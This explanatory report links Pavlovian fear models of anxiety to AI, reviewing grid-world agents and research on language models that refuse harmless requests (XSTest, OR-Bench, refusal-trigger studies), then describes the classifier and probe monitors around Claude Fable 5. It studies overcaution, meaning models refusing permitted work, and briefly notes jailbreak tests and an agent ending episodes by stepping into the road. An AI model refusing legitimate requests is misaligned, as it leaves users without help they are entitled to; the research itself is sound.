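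An ordinary learning agent combines reward and pain into a single total, so later gains can make up for early injuries. That suits a program that plays the same game thousands of times, but an animal may die of its injuries before the gains arrive. Mahajan and colleagues asked whether a separate fear system would make learning safer, and how much it would slow learning.

### Two systems and one weight

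In each episode, the agent moves through a grid from a fixed starting square to a goal worth 1 unit. Some squares are painful and take away 0.1 each time the agent enters one. One move in ten carries the agent sideways instead of in the chosen direction. An episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal, and there are 1,000 episodes in all.

The instrumental system learns from reward and pain together. It keeps a value *Q* for each action in each square and corrects it after each move:

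new *Q* = old *Q* + α × (*R* + γ × best next *Q* − old *Q*)

*R* is the reward or pain the agent has just received, with pain as a negative number. "Best next *Q*" is the value of the best action in the square it has reached. The learning rate α is 0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so later outcomes count slightly less. This is the usual prediction-error rule, except that the outcome includes what the agent expects to happen next.

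The Pavlovian system ignores rewards. It keeps a single value *V* for each square, which estimates how much pain is still to come from there:

new *V* = old *V* + α × (*p* + γ × next *V* − old *V*)

Here *p* is the size of the pain the agent has just felt, as a positive number, or 0 if it felt none. A weight ω between 0 and 1 then mixes the two systems:

score of a withdrawal = (1 − ω) × *Q* + ω × *V*

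score of any other action = (1 − ω) × *Q*

The agent tends to choose the action with the highest score, though at first it often tries the others. Suppose that in one square, moving on has a *Q* of 0.7, withdrawing has a *Q* of 0.4, and *V* is 0.2.

| ω | Score of moving on | Score of withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The agent still leans towards moving on at 0.5, but towards withdrawing at 0.9. The push to withdraw is a Pavlovian bias because it depends only on how much pain the agent expects.

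To withdraw, the agent must know which direction leads away from pain. Mahajan and colleagues determined this beforehand by training it in the same grid with the pain but without the reward. In the public reviews of *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, one reviewer called this unrealistic, because an animal would have to meet a lot of danger before it learned how to avoid it. Mahajan and colleagues treat the pre-training as a stand-in for evolution.

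### What more fear does

Raising ω from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the agent's total pain over the 1,000 episodes but increased the number of steps it needed to reach the goal. At 0.9, the agent did badly on both measures. It avoided pain so strongly that it rarely found the goal, and it kept wandering because an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. Some of its moves went astray into painful squares, so wandering longer could cause it more pain.

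The point at which more fear stops helping depends on the environment. In another grid, three routes of different lengths led to the goal, and the longest was free of pain. There, extra fear made the agent safer until ω reached about 0.7. Beyond that, both pain and steps could rise again.

In a T-shaped maze, constant fear interfered with the agent's learning. The left arm ends in a reward of 0.1 and the right arm in a reward of 1, but the way to the larger reward crosses a patch of painful squares, where even the safest path does at least 0.5 units of damage. The right arm is only slightly better once the damage and the delay are included, and an agent without the fear system chose the two arms about equally often. As ω increased, the agent went right less often and never properly learned the value of the larger reward.

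This happens because value spreads backwards from a goal one square at a time, and only when the agent goes there. If we ignore pain, the first arrival at a reward of 1 raises the value of the final move from 0 to 0.1. On the next trip, the value of the move before it rises from 0 to about 0.01. An agent needs many visits before the value of a square near the start reflects the reward at the end, and a frightened agent turns back too often to make them. Like the fox that stops digging, it lacks the experience to learn what it is missing. But the fox is following the best rule for learning, while this agent withdraws even when its own *Q* values are higher for going on.

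Mahajan and colleagues see the agent's choice of the smaller reward as partly a benefit, because refusing to suffer now for a larger gain later limits its losses. But a reviewer pointed out that a large enough reward would still lead the agent to enter a fatal square, except perhaps at particular settings. The fear system therefore protects the agent better against accumulated pain than against sudden death.

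The reviewer also doubted that the agent needs a second system, because an ordinary learner that gives more weight to each pain might avoid just as much. Mahajan and colleagues concede this, and say that their fear system may be how the brain produces punishment sensitivity, which Yamamori and colleagues linked to anxiety in their coin-and-scream task.

The two explanations predict different behavior when staying still is painful. Mahajan and colleagues built a grid to represent chronic pain, in which the agent can choose not to move, although staying still brings more pain. With a constant fear weight, the agent often froze and failed to reach the goal. A learner that only gave pain more weight would have had a stronger incentive to move.

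### Fear that fades as the agent learns

A fixed ω has to suit both a beginner, which should be careful, and an experienced agent, which knows where the pain is. Mahajan and colleagues therefore built a version in which ω depends on how surprised the agent has recently been. It keeps a running average Ω of the size of its instrumental prediction errors:

new Ω = 0.94 × old Ω + 0.06 × size of the latest error

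ω = 6.5 × Ω, up to a maximum of 1

The average starts at zero, rises with the first surprises and falls as the agent's predictions improve. In the first grid, ω settled at about 0.42, which corresponds to an average error of 0.065. The error didn't fall to zero because one move in ten still didn't go where the agent intended, and the agent could not learn to predict those moves. The average also counts good and bad surprises alike, so an unexpected reward makes this agent more fearful too.

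The flexible agent was almost as safe as the agent with ω fixed at 0.5, and it needed far fewer steps. However, for each grid, Mahajan and colleagues had searched for the two numbers in the formula that gave the best balance of pain and steps. They make what they describe as a modest claim, that some setting eases the conflict between safety and speed. They tested only three fixed weights, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a fixed weight chosen as carefully might have narrowed the gap.

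Stronger evidence comes from a test in which the researchers moved the goal to another corner after 500 episodes. The flexible agent found the new location efficiently, while the agent with ω fixed at 0.5 remained rigid and learned less about that location's value.

### Jellyfish in virtual reality

To test whether people also reduce fear's influence as they learn, Mahajan and colleagues put 28 healthy volunteers in virtual-reality headsets. On each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and turned one of four colors, and the volunteer either touched it or pulled their hand back. A wrong choice usually led to a painful electric shock.

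| Jellyfish | First 120 trials | Last 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Touching is right | Touching is right |
| 2 | Pulling back is right | Pulling back is right |
| 3 | Shock half the time, whatever she does | Touching is right |
| 4 | Shock half the time, whatever she does | Pulling back is right |

The right choice still led to a shock 20% of the time, and the wrong choice 80% of the time. Volunteers received 89 shocks on average, compared with the 120 they could expect from choosing at random.

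If fear pushes people to withdraw, they should wrongly pull back from jellyfish they ought to touch, and should touch more slowly than they pull back. If that push depends on uncertainty, both biases should shrink in the second half. The direct measures of behavior did not confirm these predictions. The bias in choices narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0504), and the bias in reaction times missed it by more (p = 0.09). Neither bias shrank significantly (p = 0.76 for choices and 0.15 for reaction times). Overall, volunteers touched the jellyfish significantly more often than they pulled back.

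Mahajan and colleagues consider these measures too noisy, partly because they can't distinguish withdrawal caused by fear from random withdrawal. They instead compared how well four models predicted the volunteers' behavior. The scores below measure prediction error, adjusted for each model's complexity, so lower scores are better.

| Model | Choices only | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
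| Learning from shocks | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| The same, plus a constant preference for touching or pulling back | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| The same, plus a fixed fear weight | 7,948 | 12,296 |
| The same, with a flexible fear weight instead | 7,864 | 12,206 |

The flexible model predicted best in both cases. But the constant preference improved the predictions most, and a fixed fear weight added very little. The evidence for a fear system in this experiment therefore comes mostly from the improvement from letting the weight change.

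That improvement may have another cause. In the mixing formula, a falling ω also gives the learned values more influence. If ω drops from 0.6 to 0.2, their weight doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, and the model's choices become more consistent. People usually become more consistent with practice whether or not they are less afraid, and none of the three simpler models allows for that. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because uncertainty only fell during the session. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include jellyfish that become less predictable.

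The reviewer who doubted the need for a second system found the task artificial too, since nobody would willingly keep touching jellyfish after dozens of stings, and real jellyfish don't sting people for pulling away. Mahajan and colleagues also had 16 people walk through a virtual maze with three routes, but that experiment copied the grid's layout, so it provides little evidence about fear in other surroundings.

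### Fear that is always too strong and fear that fails to fade

Earlier accounts suggest that the fear system always has too much influence in people with anxiety disorders. Mahajan and colleagues propose that its influence may instead be normal at first but fail to fade once a situation becomes predictable. They suggest that the same fault could keep people with chronic pain from moving, so they never discover that moving would help.

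Suppose a healthy person's ω falls from 0.6 to 0.2 as she gets used to a new office. A colleague whose fear is always too strong might stay at 0.9, and a second colleague, whose fear doesn't fade, might stay at 0.6. After a month, both are more fearful than she is. Only a measurement from the first days would show that the second colleague started at the same level as she did.

Existing results can't distinguish between these accounts. Mkrtchian and colleagues found a stronger Pavlovian bias in patients, but a model that assumes a constant bias would give that result under either account. A third possibility is that a patient's ω responds normally to uncertainty but stays high because outcomes keep surprising her, perhaps because she learns slowly.

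The accounts imply different treatments. If the problem is that fear fails to fade, Mahajan and colleagues would help patients tell what they can control from what they can't, as some forms of cognitive-behavioral therapy already do, rather than train them to suppress the fear. eLife's *Inflexible anxieties*, a summary for general readers, presents fear that fails to fade as a possible explanation of anxiety disorders. This is still a hypothesis, because none of the volunteers in the experiment was a patient.

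### An agent that expects to choose badly

People who can avoid a danger later don't need to fear it now. The office worker can safely walk into a building with a lift, because she can still take the stairs. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) argue in *Anxiety, avoidance, and sequential evaluation* that anxious people are afraid anyway, because they expect to fail when they try to avoid the danger later.

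The ordinary instrumental rule assumes that the agent will take the best action at its next step. The pessimistic version uses a mixture of the best and the worst:

value of the next situation = (1 − β) × best option there + β × worst option there

Suppose getting into the lift counts as −10 and turning back counts as 0 at every stage. If we ignore delay, the office worker's values would be as follows.

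| Where she is | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the lift doors | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| In the lobby | 0 | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| In the street outside | 0 | −0.01 | −1.25 |
| At home | 0 | −0.001 | −0.63 |

She thinks equally badly of the lift itself in all three columns. But with β at 0.5 she is uneasy before she leaves home, because she half expects to end up in the lift against her better judgement. Zorowitz and colleagues use this one false belief to explain exaggerated threat estimates, the spread of fear and persistent avoidance. Fear spreads here to places that lead to the danger, rather than to things that look like it, as in the ring task.

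Successful avoidance would not reassure this agent, because the formula keeps giving weight to the worst option at the doors however often it turns back there. Confidence in its own future choices should help, which fits the idea behind cognitive-behavioral therapy that patients underestimate their ability to cope. According to the review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, the model also offers a way to link anxiety and depression through beliefs about one's own competence and control.

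Most laboratory experiments on anxiety can't reveal such a belief, because the volunteer makes one choice and gets the result. Yamamori and Robinson suggest that these single-step tasks may be better models of fear, and that anxiety may have more to do with problems that involve several steps. The jellyfish task also has only one step, so it can't test the grid simulations' findings about longer journeys.

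### An agent that attends to the worst outcomes

Chris Gagne and Peter Dayan describe an agent that has no false beliefs but judges each option by an average of its worst outcomes, a measure from finance called conditional value-at-risk. Their 2022 paper, *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry*, applies this measure to both avoidance and worry.

Suppose an option gains 1 unit 95% of the time and loses 10 units 5% of the time.

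| Share of outcomes the agent considers | Value of the option |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.45 |
| The worst 50% | −0.10 |
| The worst 10% | −4.50 |
| The worst 5% | −10.00 |

An agent that considers all the possible outcomes should accept the gamble, while one that considers only the worst half should refuse it. Both know the true probabilities, so the cautious agent, like a person who gives harm a high weight, has no false belief to correct. But the agent's caution applies to the worst outcomes even when they are small gains rather than harms.

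Over a series of decisions, the results depend on how the agent applies the rule. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) distinguish three ways in which risk can average out or multiply. If an agent considers the worst 10% of outcomes separately at each of three steps, it may plan for a run of bad luck with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If it considers the worst 10% of whole journeys instead, early bad luck can make it bolder, because it has already had the misfortune it was guarding against. Dayan calls this a "justified gambler's fallacy".

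An agent of this kind also has a reason to worry, because it can plan when nothing is happening and the plans that matter most to it concern disasters. In the title of an earlier presentation, Gagne and Dayan (2020) call avoidance and pathological worry "optimal" for people with exaggerated risk preferences. Mahajan and colleagues say that the worst-outcome agent correctly solves the wrong problem, whereas their own fear-biased agent is working on the right problem but solves it incorrectly.

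The three agents would behave differently in situations that an experimenter could set up. The predictions below follow from the rules of each model.

| Situation | Agent with a fear system | Pessimistic agent | Worst-outcome agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger lies ahead, but turning back always works | Calm if it has always turned back in time | Afraid from a distance | Calm |
| An option carries a rare disaster that no later choice can prevent | Cautious in proportion to the average pain | Judges the option by its average result | Refuses |
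| Acting is certain to prevent pain | May hold back | Acts | Acts |

Zorowitz's and Gagne and Dayan's models are theoretical proposals, and a patient could have more than one of these faults.

### Artificial agents with built-in fear

In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) simulated four agents searching a 24 × 36 grid for a hidden radio transmitter. They cite Mahajan's model as a forerunner. A Pavlovian module drew the agents towards gateways and away from areas without satellite navigation. The researchers report that these agents learned faster and more safely than agents without the module. But the designers had assigned gateways a value of +8 and areas without satellite navigation −8 in advance, so part of the advantage may have come from these preset values.

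Built-in fear can also make an agent avoid a place long after it has any reason to. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a simulated robot that does this even when it can see the whole map and a safe route is open. The robot chooses the path with the lowest total score, which includes a penalty it has learned from bad experiences. If an ordinary square adds 1 and the penalty adds 20, the robot will go up to 20 squares out of its way. Howard compares this to a phobia. But the detour follows from the size of the penalty, so the example illustrates how such avoidance could arise without showing that it is likely in working robots.

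Howard also describes an agent that always moves to the least frightening neighboring square and so steps back and forth between two squares forever. A small penalty for undoing the last move would break this loop. He argues that such patches leave deeper faults in place, and proposes an evolutionary search to create worlds that expose them.

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing overgeneralization in a machine in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*. Their agent has to walk along a simulated pavement to a goal. Stepping into the road ends the episode but brings no penalty, so the agent can't learn from it in the usual way. The researchers gave the agent a memory of short image sequences showing an approach to the road, and penalized it whenever its recent movements looked similar enough to them. With a low threshold, even a loose resemblance brought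 a penalty. The researchers compare this to generalized anxiety disorder.

| Agent | Average steps survived (maximum 150) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Low threshold (0.25) | 129 | 0.001 |
| Middle threshold (0.60) | 135 | 0.000 |
| High threshold (0.95) | 108 | 0.001 |
| Earlier method, based on single images | 61 | 0.000 |

In the five-run averages that Sanchez and colleagues report, the agent with the middle threshold survived longest, and none of the agents earned more than a trace of reward. A method that starts from a known good solution earns about 0.77. These figures don't support their conclusion that the low threshold kept the agent safer but severely limited what it could do. Because the agents almost never reached the goal, the experiment can't measure how much reward is lost to excessive fear.

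The earlier method's failure is more informative because it shows that fear present everywhere doesn't steer an agent away from anything in particular. The method penalized the agent at nearly every step, so the agent did best by ending the episode quickly, and one way to do that was to step into the road.

All of these agents act in small artificial worlds with only a few possible actions, and their designers chose what counts as pain and how much it matters. The simulations show that a mechanism can produce phobia-like behavior, but not how often it would do so in a robot outside the laboratory or whether it operates in a patient. Sanchez and colleagues advise against using their method in critical infrastructure, because a badly set threshold could make an agent take unexpected risks.

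## Language models that learn to refuse too widely

The simulated agents could avoid only squares on a grid, but language models answer requests on almost any subject. Many refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In 2023, researchers asked Meta's Llama 2 model where they could buy a can of coke. It replied that the request was harmful and illegal and that it could not help anyone obtain drugs.

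### How developers train a model to refuse

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and at each point it gives every possible next piece a probability. Without further training, it will often help with a burglary as readily as with a birthday party. Developers therefore collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the model until the refusal becomes the probable reply. They usually add ordinary requests with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The adjustments reduce a total error:

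total error = α × error on harmful requests + (1 − α) × error on harmless requests

The error on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired reply. The error is 0.69 if that probability is 50% and 0.11 if it is 90%. The weight α ranges from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the model trains only on refusals, and at α = 0.2 each harmful example counts a quarter as much as each harmless one.

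### Tests that made the fault measurable

Most early safety tests checked only for harmful replies, so a model that refused everything would have passed. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. Many pairs of safe and unsafe questions differ by only a few words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program) and how to kill a person.

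Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. It did worst on the 25 questions about violence in a safe setting, such as a video game, and fully refused 24 of them. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request, was part of the cause. Without it, full refusals fell to 14%. A model from the company Mistral answered nearly all the safe questions but also complied with some of the most unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues blame over-refusal on "lexical overfitting", meaning the models react too strongly to particular words.

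Newer models soon answered almost all of XSTest, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of test requests. One model generated harmful requests and rewrote each into five harmless ones that still sounded risky. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. This produced 80,000 requests, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused.

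A model's refusal rate depends heavily on the test. In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 refused 5% of XSTest's safe questions but 67% of the OR-Bench requests they tried. Because both tests consist of requests that sound dangerous, neither figure shows how often the model would refuse in everyday use.

### Refusal triggers and their gradient

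*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models trained to refuse harmful requests also learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts of those requests, which the paper calls "refusal triggers". For example, one harmful request in a training set asks for "the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet" and steal documents from an office. Most of its content is harmless, since people often need help with cabinets, documents and offices. But the training example pairs the whole request with a refusal and doesn't mark which part justifies it.

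To test the idea, the researchers used GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to remove the harm from each training request and keep everything else. The burglary request became one for the steps to get documents from an office filing cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o then reworded each harmless request three times, each version less similar to the original. The last version of the filing cabinet request was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office environment.

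Xue and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses and trained it to refuse. The table shows how often it refused harmless requests after this training.

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained with α = 0.2 | Trained on refusals only (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training request with the harm removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100.0% |
| Same content, different words | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100.0% |
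| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

Each column is a generalization gradient, like the curves from the ring task. After training on refusals alone, the curve is almost flat and close to its maximum. At α = 0.2, the curve is lower and falls by 26 percentage points from the first row to the last, but the model refuses even the most distant rewordings nearly half the time. Llama 2, which Xue and colleagues trained by a slightly different method, showed the same pattern with somewhat lower refusal rates.

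Changing the words without changing the content made almost no difference, which suggests that the refusals depend on more than a few alarming words. But the rewordings kept most of the important nouns, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of words from that of meaning. Xue and colleagues also found that everyday requests the model refused were closer to the refusal triggers in its internal activity than those it answered.

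Resemblance to harmful requests doesn't explain all the refusals. After training with about 22,000 ordinary requests as the harmless examples, the Llama 3 model went from refusing no grade-school math problems to refusing 96% of them, though they have very little in common with requests about burglary. These refusals are more like the ratings of the patients in the ring task who judged even a blank screen to be risky.

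### Closely matched harmless examples

If harmless wording causes unnecessary refusals, developers can give the model examples in which the same wording gets a helpful answer. Xue and colleagues replaced the 22,000 ordinary requests with 248 based on the refusal triggers. This resembles discrimination training for people.

| What the researchers measured | Before training | 22,000 ordinary examples | 248 matched examples |
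|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of everyday requests | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusals of math problems | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusals of hard OR-Bench requests | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples prevented many refusals, but the model also complied with harmful requests more often. In this experiment, it still refused everyday requests four times as often as it had before training, although the paper's text reports that refusals fell below their original level. They did fall below it on a few tests with other training methods.

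Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage a harmful answer does. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and the rates in the table apply. In 10,000 requests, the matched examples would prevent about 3,575 needless refusals and allow between six and seven more harmful answers. They would be the better choice unless a harmful answer was more than about 540 times as damaging as a needless refusal. The damage might reach that level for an answer about biological weapons but not for one about shoplifting, so a single policy for all subjects is unlikely to be best.

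The examples must match closely. When Xue and colleagues built them from the rewordings that left out one detail, the model refused 54.6% of everyday requests. With the rewordings that left out several details, it refused 60.3%, slightly more than with the ordinary examples.

They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a method that can miss a polite evasion or miscount a partly helpful answer. They also trained only small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

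### Why correct examples may not be enough

A model may keep refusing harmless look-alikes even after training on helpful answers to them. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. Each training example shifts the model's parameters in some direction. Harmful examples shift them in similar directions, so their effects add up, while harmless look-alikes shift them in many different directions, so their effects partly cancel out.

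A push from the harmful examples also changes the replies to look-alikes. Let the "lead" of refusal be the logarithm of its probability minus the logarithm of the helpful answer's probability. For a small training step,

change in lead ≈ step size × (overlap with refusing − overlap with helping)

The two overlaps measure how closely the push from the harmful examples matches the push that would make the model refuse the look-alike, and how closely it matches the push that would make the model help. In Llama 2, Chen and colleagues found a closer match with refusing. Learning to refuse requests for help with a burglary therefore tends to make the model refuse the harmless question about the filing cabinet too, even though the training set contains the correct answer to it.

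Their remedy removes the part of each look-alike's push that lies along directions the harmful examples share. They also change the training to keep the model's internal activity for the two kinds of request further apart. They report that this reduced over-refusal by up to 14% in relative terms compared with the next best method, without making the models less safe.

### The form of the refusal

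The wording of refusals in training examples also affects how widely a model learns to refuse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, point out that most of these refusals begin with a stock apology and then give a reason. They trained several models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the form of the replies to the harmful ones. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The last two columns come from two different sets of harmful requests.

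| Reply to harmful requests in training | Safe XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests fulfilled, first set | Harmful requests fulfilled, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

The model would not explain how to blow up a balloon after training with stock refusals, but it did after training with reasons only, and it still would not help blow up a house. Compliance with harmful requests rose slightly on the second set, but the reason-only version did about as well as the stock-refusal version on four tests that use trick wording to get around a model's training.

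A stock opening seems to make a model answer fewer safe questions even when the opening isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, the model answered 44% of the safe questions, compared with 71% for reasons alone. They suggest that a fixed opening helps the model link a risky-sounding word directly to a type of reply. Using 15 different refusals instead of one raised the share of safe questions answered from 39% to 55%, still well below the 71% for reasons alone.

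In another test, they added the stock refusal only to training requests that contained one particular word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while its answers about drugs and stealing didn't change. The results for "money" are less convincing. The share of harmless money questions that the model answered fell from 60% to 36% when the refusals were attached to that word, but it also fell to 42% when they were attached to any of the other four words.

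### A harmless request that still gets a refusal

The office worker might refuse to take the lift because she overestimates the danger, or she might judge the danger correctly and still be unable to step inside. Similarly, a model that refuses a harmless request may have misclassified it as harmful, or may refuse despite classifying it correctly. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of three small models to distinguish these two cases.

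They measured this activity at the last word of the user's request and again at the end of the fixed formatting text that follows every request. At each point, they compared it with the average activity for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. Wrongly refused requests were on average closer to the harmless ones at the first point, but closer to the harmful ones at the second.

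To check that the two signals do different things, Zhao and colleagues gave the model harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm, and added one signal or the other while the model processed the request. When they added the harmfulness signal, the model tended to answer that the request could cause harm. The refusal signal did not have this effect, although adding it does make a model refuse ordinary requests.

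These models seem to go wrong after they have classified a request as harmless, which resembles Pavlovian bias in people. The result is an average, so the models may still have misclassified some requests.

Chen and colleagues plotted Llama 2's internal activity and found that harmful requests and harmless look-alikes were separated midway through the model's processing but overlapped more towards the end of it. They suggest that this overlap makes it harder for the model to tell the two apart. But they took their measurements at the end of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that activity mainly reflects the coming reply, so the overlap may show only that the model was about to refuse both kinds of request.

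### Whether refusing more makes a model safer

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation between how often models refuse harmless requests and how often they comply with harmful ones (r = −0.03). It tested 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. If models had to over-refuse to be safe, as a good smoke detector has to give frequent false alarms, those that refused more harmless requests should have complied with fewer harmful ones. The table shows four of the models on OR-Bench.

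| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen made almost no errors of either kind, while Airavata, an Indian model, made many of both. Refusing a lot is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety on this test. But the near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata. Without it, the correlation in the published figures is about −0.38, which is consistent with refusing more helping somewhat, though with so few models it could also be due to chance.

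The measurements of harmful compliance are unreliable too. Al Hasan and Biswas used two of the tested models to judge every reply. The judges agreed almost perfectly on how often each model over-refused (r = 0.99) but poorly on how often it complied with harmful requests (r = 0.36), and this kind of noise can hide a real relationship.

Earlier results, however, suggest that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two refusal rates across 32 models. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency among four models. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 4% of safe requests and refused 81% of unsafe ones, while Qwen2-VL refused about 27% and 91%.

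Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted as safe. Cui and colleagues measured safety by how often a model refused harmful requests, which favors models that refuse a lot. Al Hasan and Biswas counted only harmful replies as failures, so a model could also pass by answering a hateful question with a correction. The audit's measure is closer to what matters, but its results are noisy and include one extreme model, so the size of the tradeoff remains uncertain. It does show that some models over-refuse far more than others without being any safer.

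Over-refusal can also affect some groups of people more than others. In the audit, a Llama 3 model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, because the reply might seem discriminatory. A slightly newer version refused 16% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

Most of the models in the audit are small, and many are old by current standards. Larger commercial models can over-refuse too. *Health-ORSC-Bench*, which tested 30 models including GPT-5 and Claude 4, reports that safety-optimised models often refuse up to 80% of its hardest harmless health questions.

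### How far the parallel with anxiety holds

Over-refusal and overgeneralized fear can be compared without assuming that a model feels anything.

| | Overgeneralized fear | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the learning | Harmful experiences, such as shocks or panic attacks | Examples of the desired reply |
| Spread | To things that resemble the threat | To requests that resemble harmful ones |
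| What raises the whole curve | Expecting danger everywhere | More weight on refusals in training |
| Standard for "too much" | Usually the responses of healthy people | A judgement that the request is harmless |
| Why it persists | Avoidance can remove the evidence against it | Developers have not corrected it |
| Who bears the loss | Mainly the person who avoids | Mainly the user who gets no answer |

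People with anxiety disorders and over-cautious models are most alike in how their caution spreads to things that resemble a threat. Both meet harmful examples that also have many harmless features, and have to work out which features signal the harm. The error is easier to demonstrate in models. Some fear of the intermediate rings in the ring task is reasonable, but when researchers remove the harm from a request, they know the model should answer it.

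Raising α, like raising the office worker's harm weight, makes a defensive response more likely in general. But α affects what the model learns, while her harm weight affects what she decides once she has estimated the risk. A model that could perfectly tell harmful requests from harmless ones should, in principle, learn to treat both correctly at any α between 0 and 1. Raising α leads to needless refusals where the model confuses the two, so better examples can help more than a lower α.

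Norbury and colleagues found that expectations of harm spread widely from one shape to similar ones, while expectations of safety hardly spread at all. Language models fit this pattern only in part. Harmless examples reduced refusals of everyday requests only if they closely matched the refusal triggers. But the correction spread as far as math problems, where the same 248 examples cut refusals from 96% to 1%, even though none of them was designed to teach math.

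The office worker's mistake and the model's last for different reasons. The office worker takes the stairs, so she misses the uneventful lift rides that could correct her estimate of the danger. A model in ordinary use would learn nothing from answering a harmless request, because its parameters don't change after each conversation. Its refusals persist because of its training, which developers can correct without waiting for it to answer requests it now refuses. Unlike a therapist treating a patient, they can test the model on 80,000 harmless requests in an afternoon, change the training examples and train it again.

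Reinforcement learning could be a partial exception. The model learns from the scores its own replies receive, so a model that always refused a certain kind of question would never receive the high score for a helpful answer. But in Xue and colleagues' experiments, the Llama 3 model refused 7% of everyday requests after reinforcement learning, compared with 57% after training on fixed examples, when both methods used the same ordinary requests as harmless examples.

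Developers can still miss the evidence that a model refuses too widely if they test it only on harmful requests, because they will see each refusal as a success.

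## Claude Fable 5 and its wide safety margin

When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it knew that the model's safeguards would stop many harmless requests. Developers usually find out after a release that a model refuses too much. Fable 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic had decided that answering a dangerous request would be far worse than stopping a harmless one.

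### One model under two names

On June 9, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations that defend important software. Fable 5 went to the public with added classifiers, separate AI programs that watch for dangerous requests. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. The system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, lists a fourth subject, the development of frontier language models (Anthropic, 2026).

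When a classifier blocks a request in one of Claude's apps, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 explains how the cybersecurity check works. A probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and picks out anything related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines those conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the request.

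A classifier can therefore block a request that Fable itself would have answered. The user may not care whether the classifier or the model caused the refusal, but the remedies differ because Anthropic can retrain a classifier without changing the model.

### What the margin blocks

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders could use the answer.

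| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block "a large fraction" |
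| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing security updates | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

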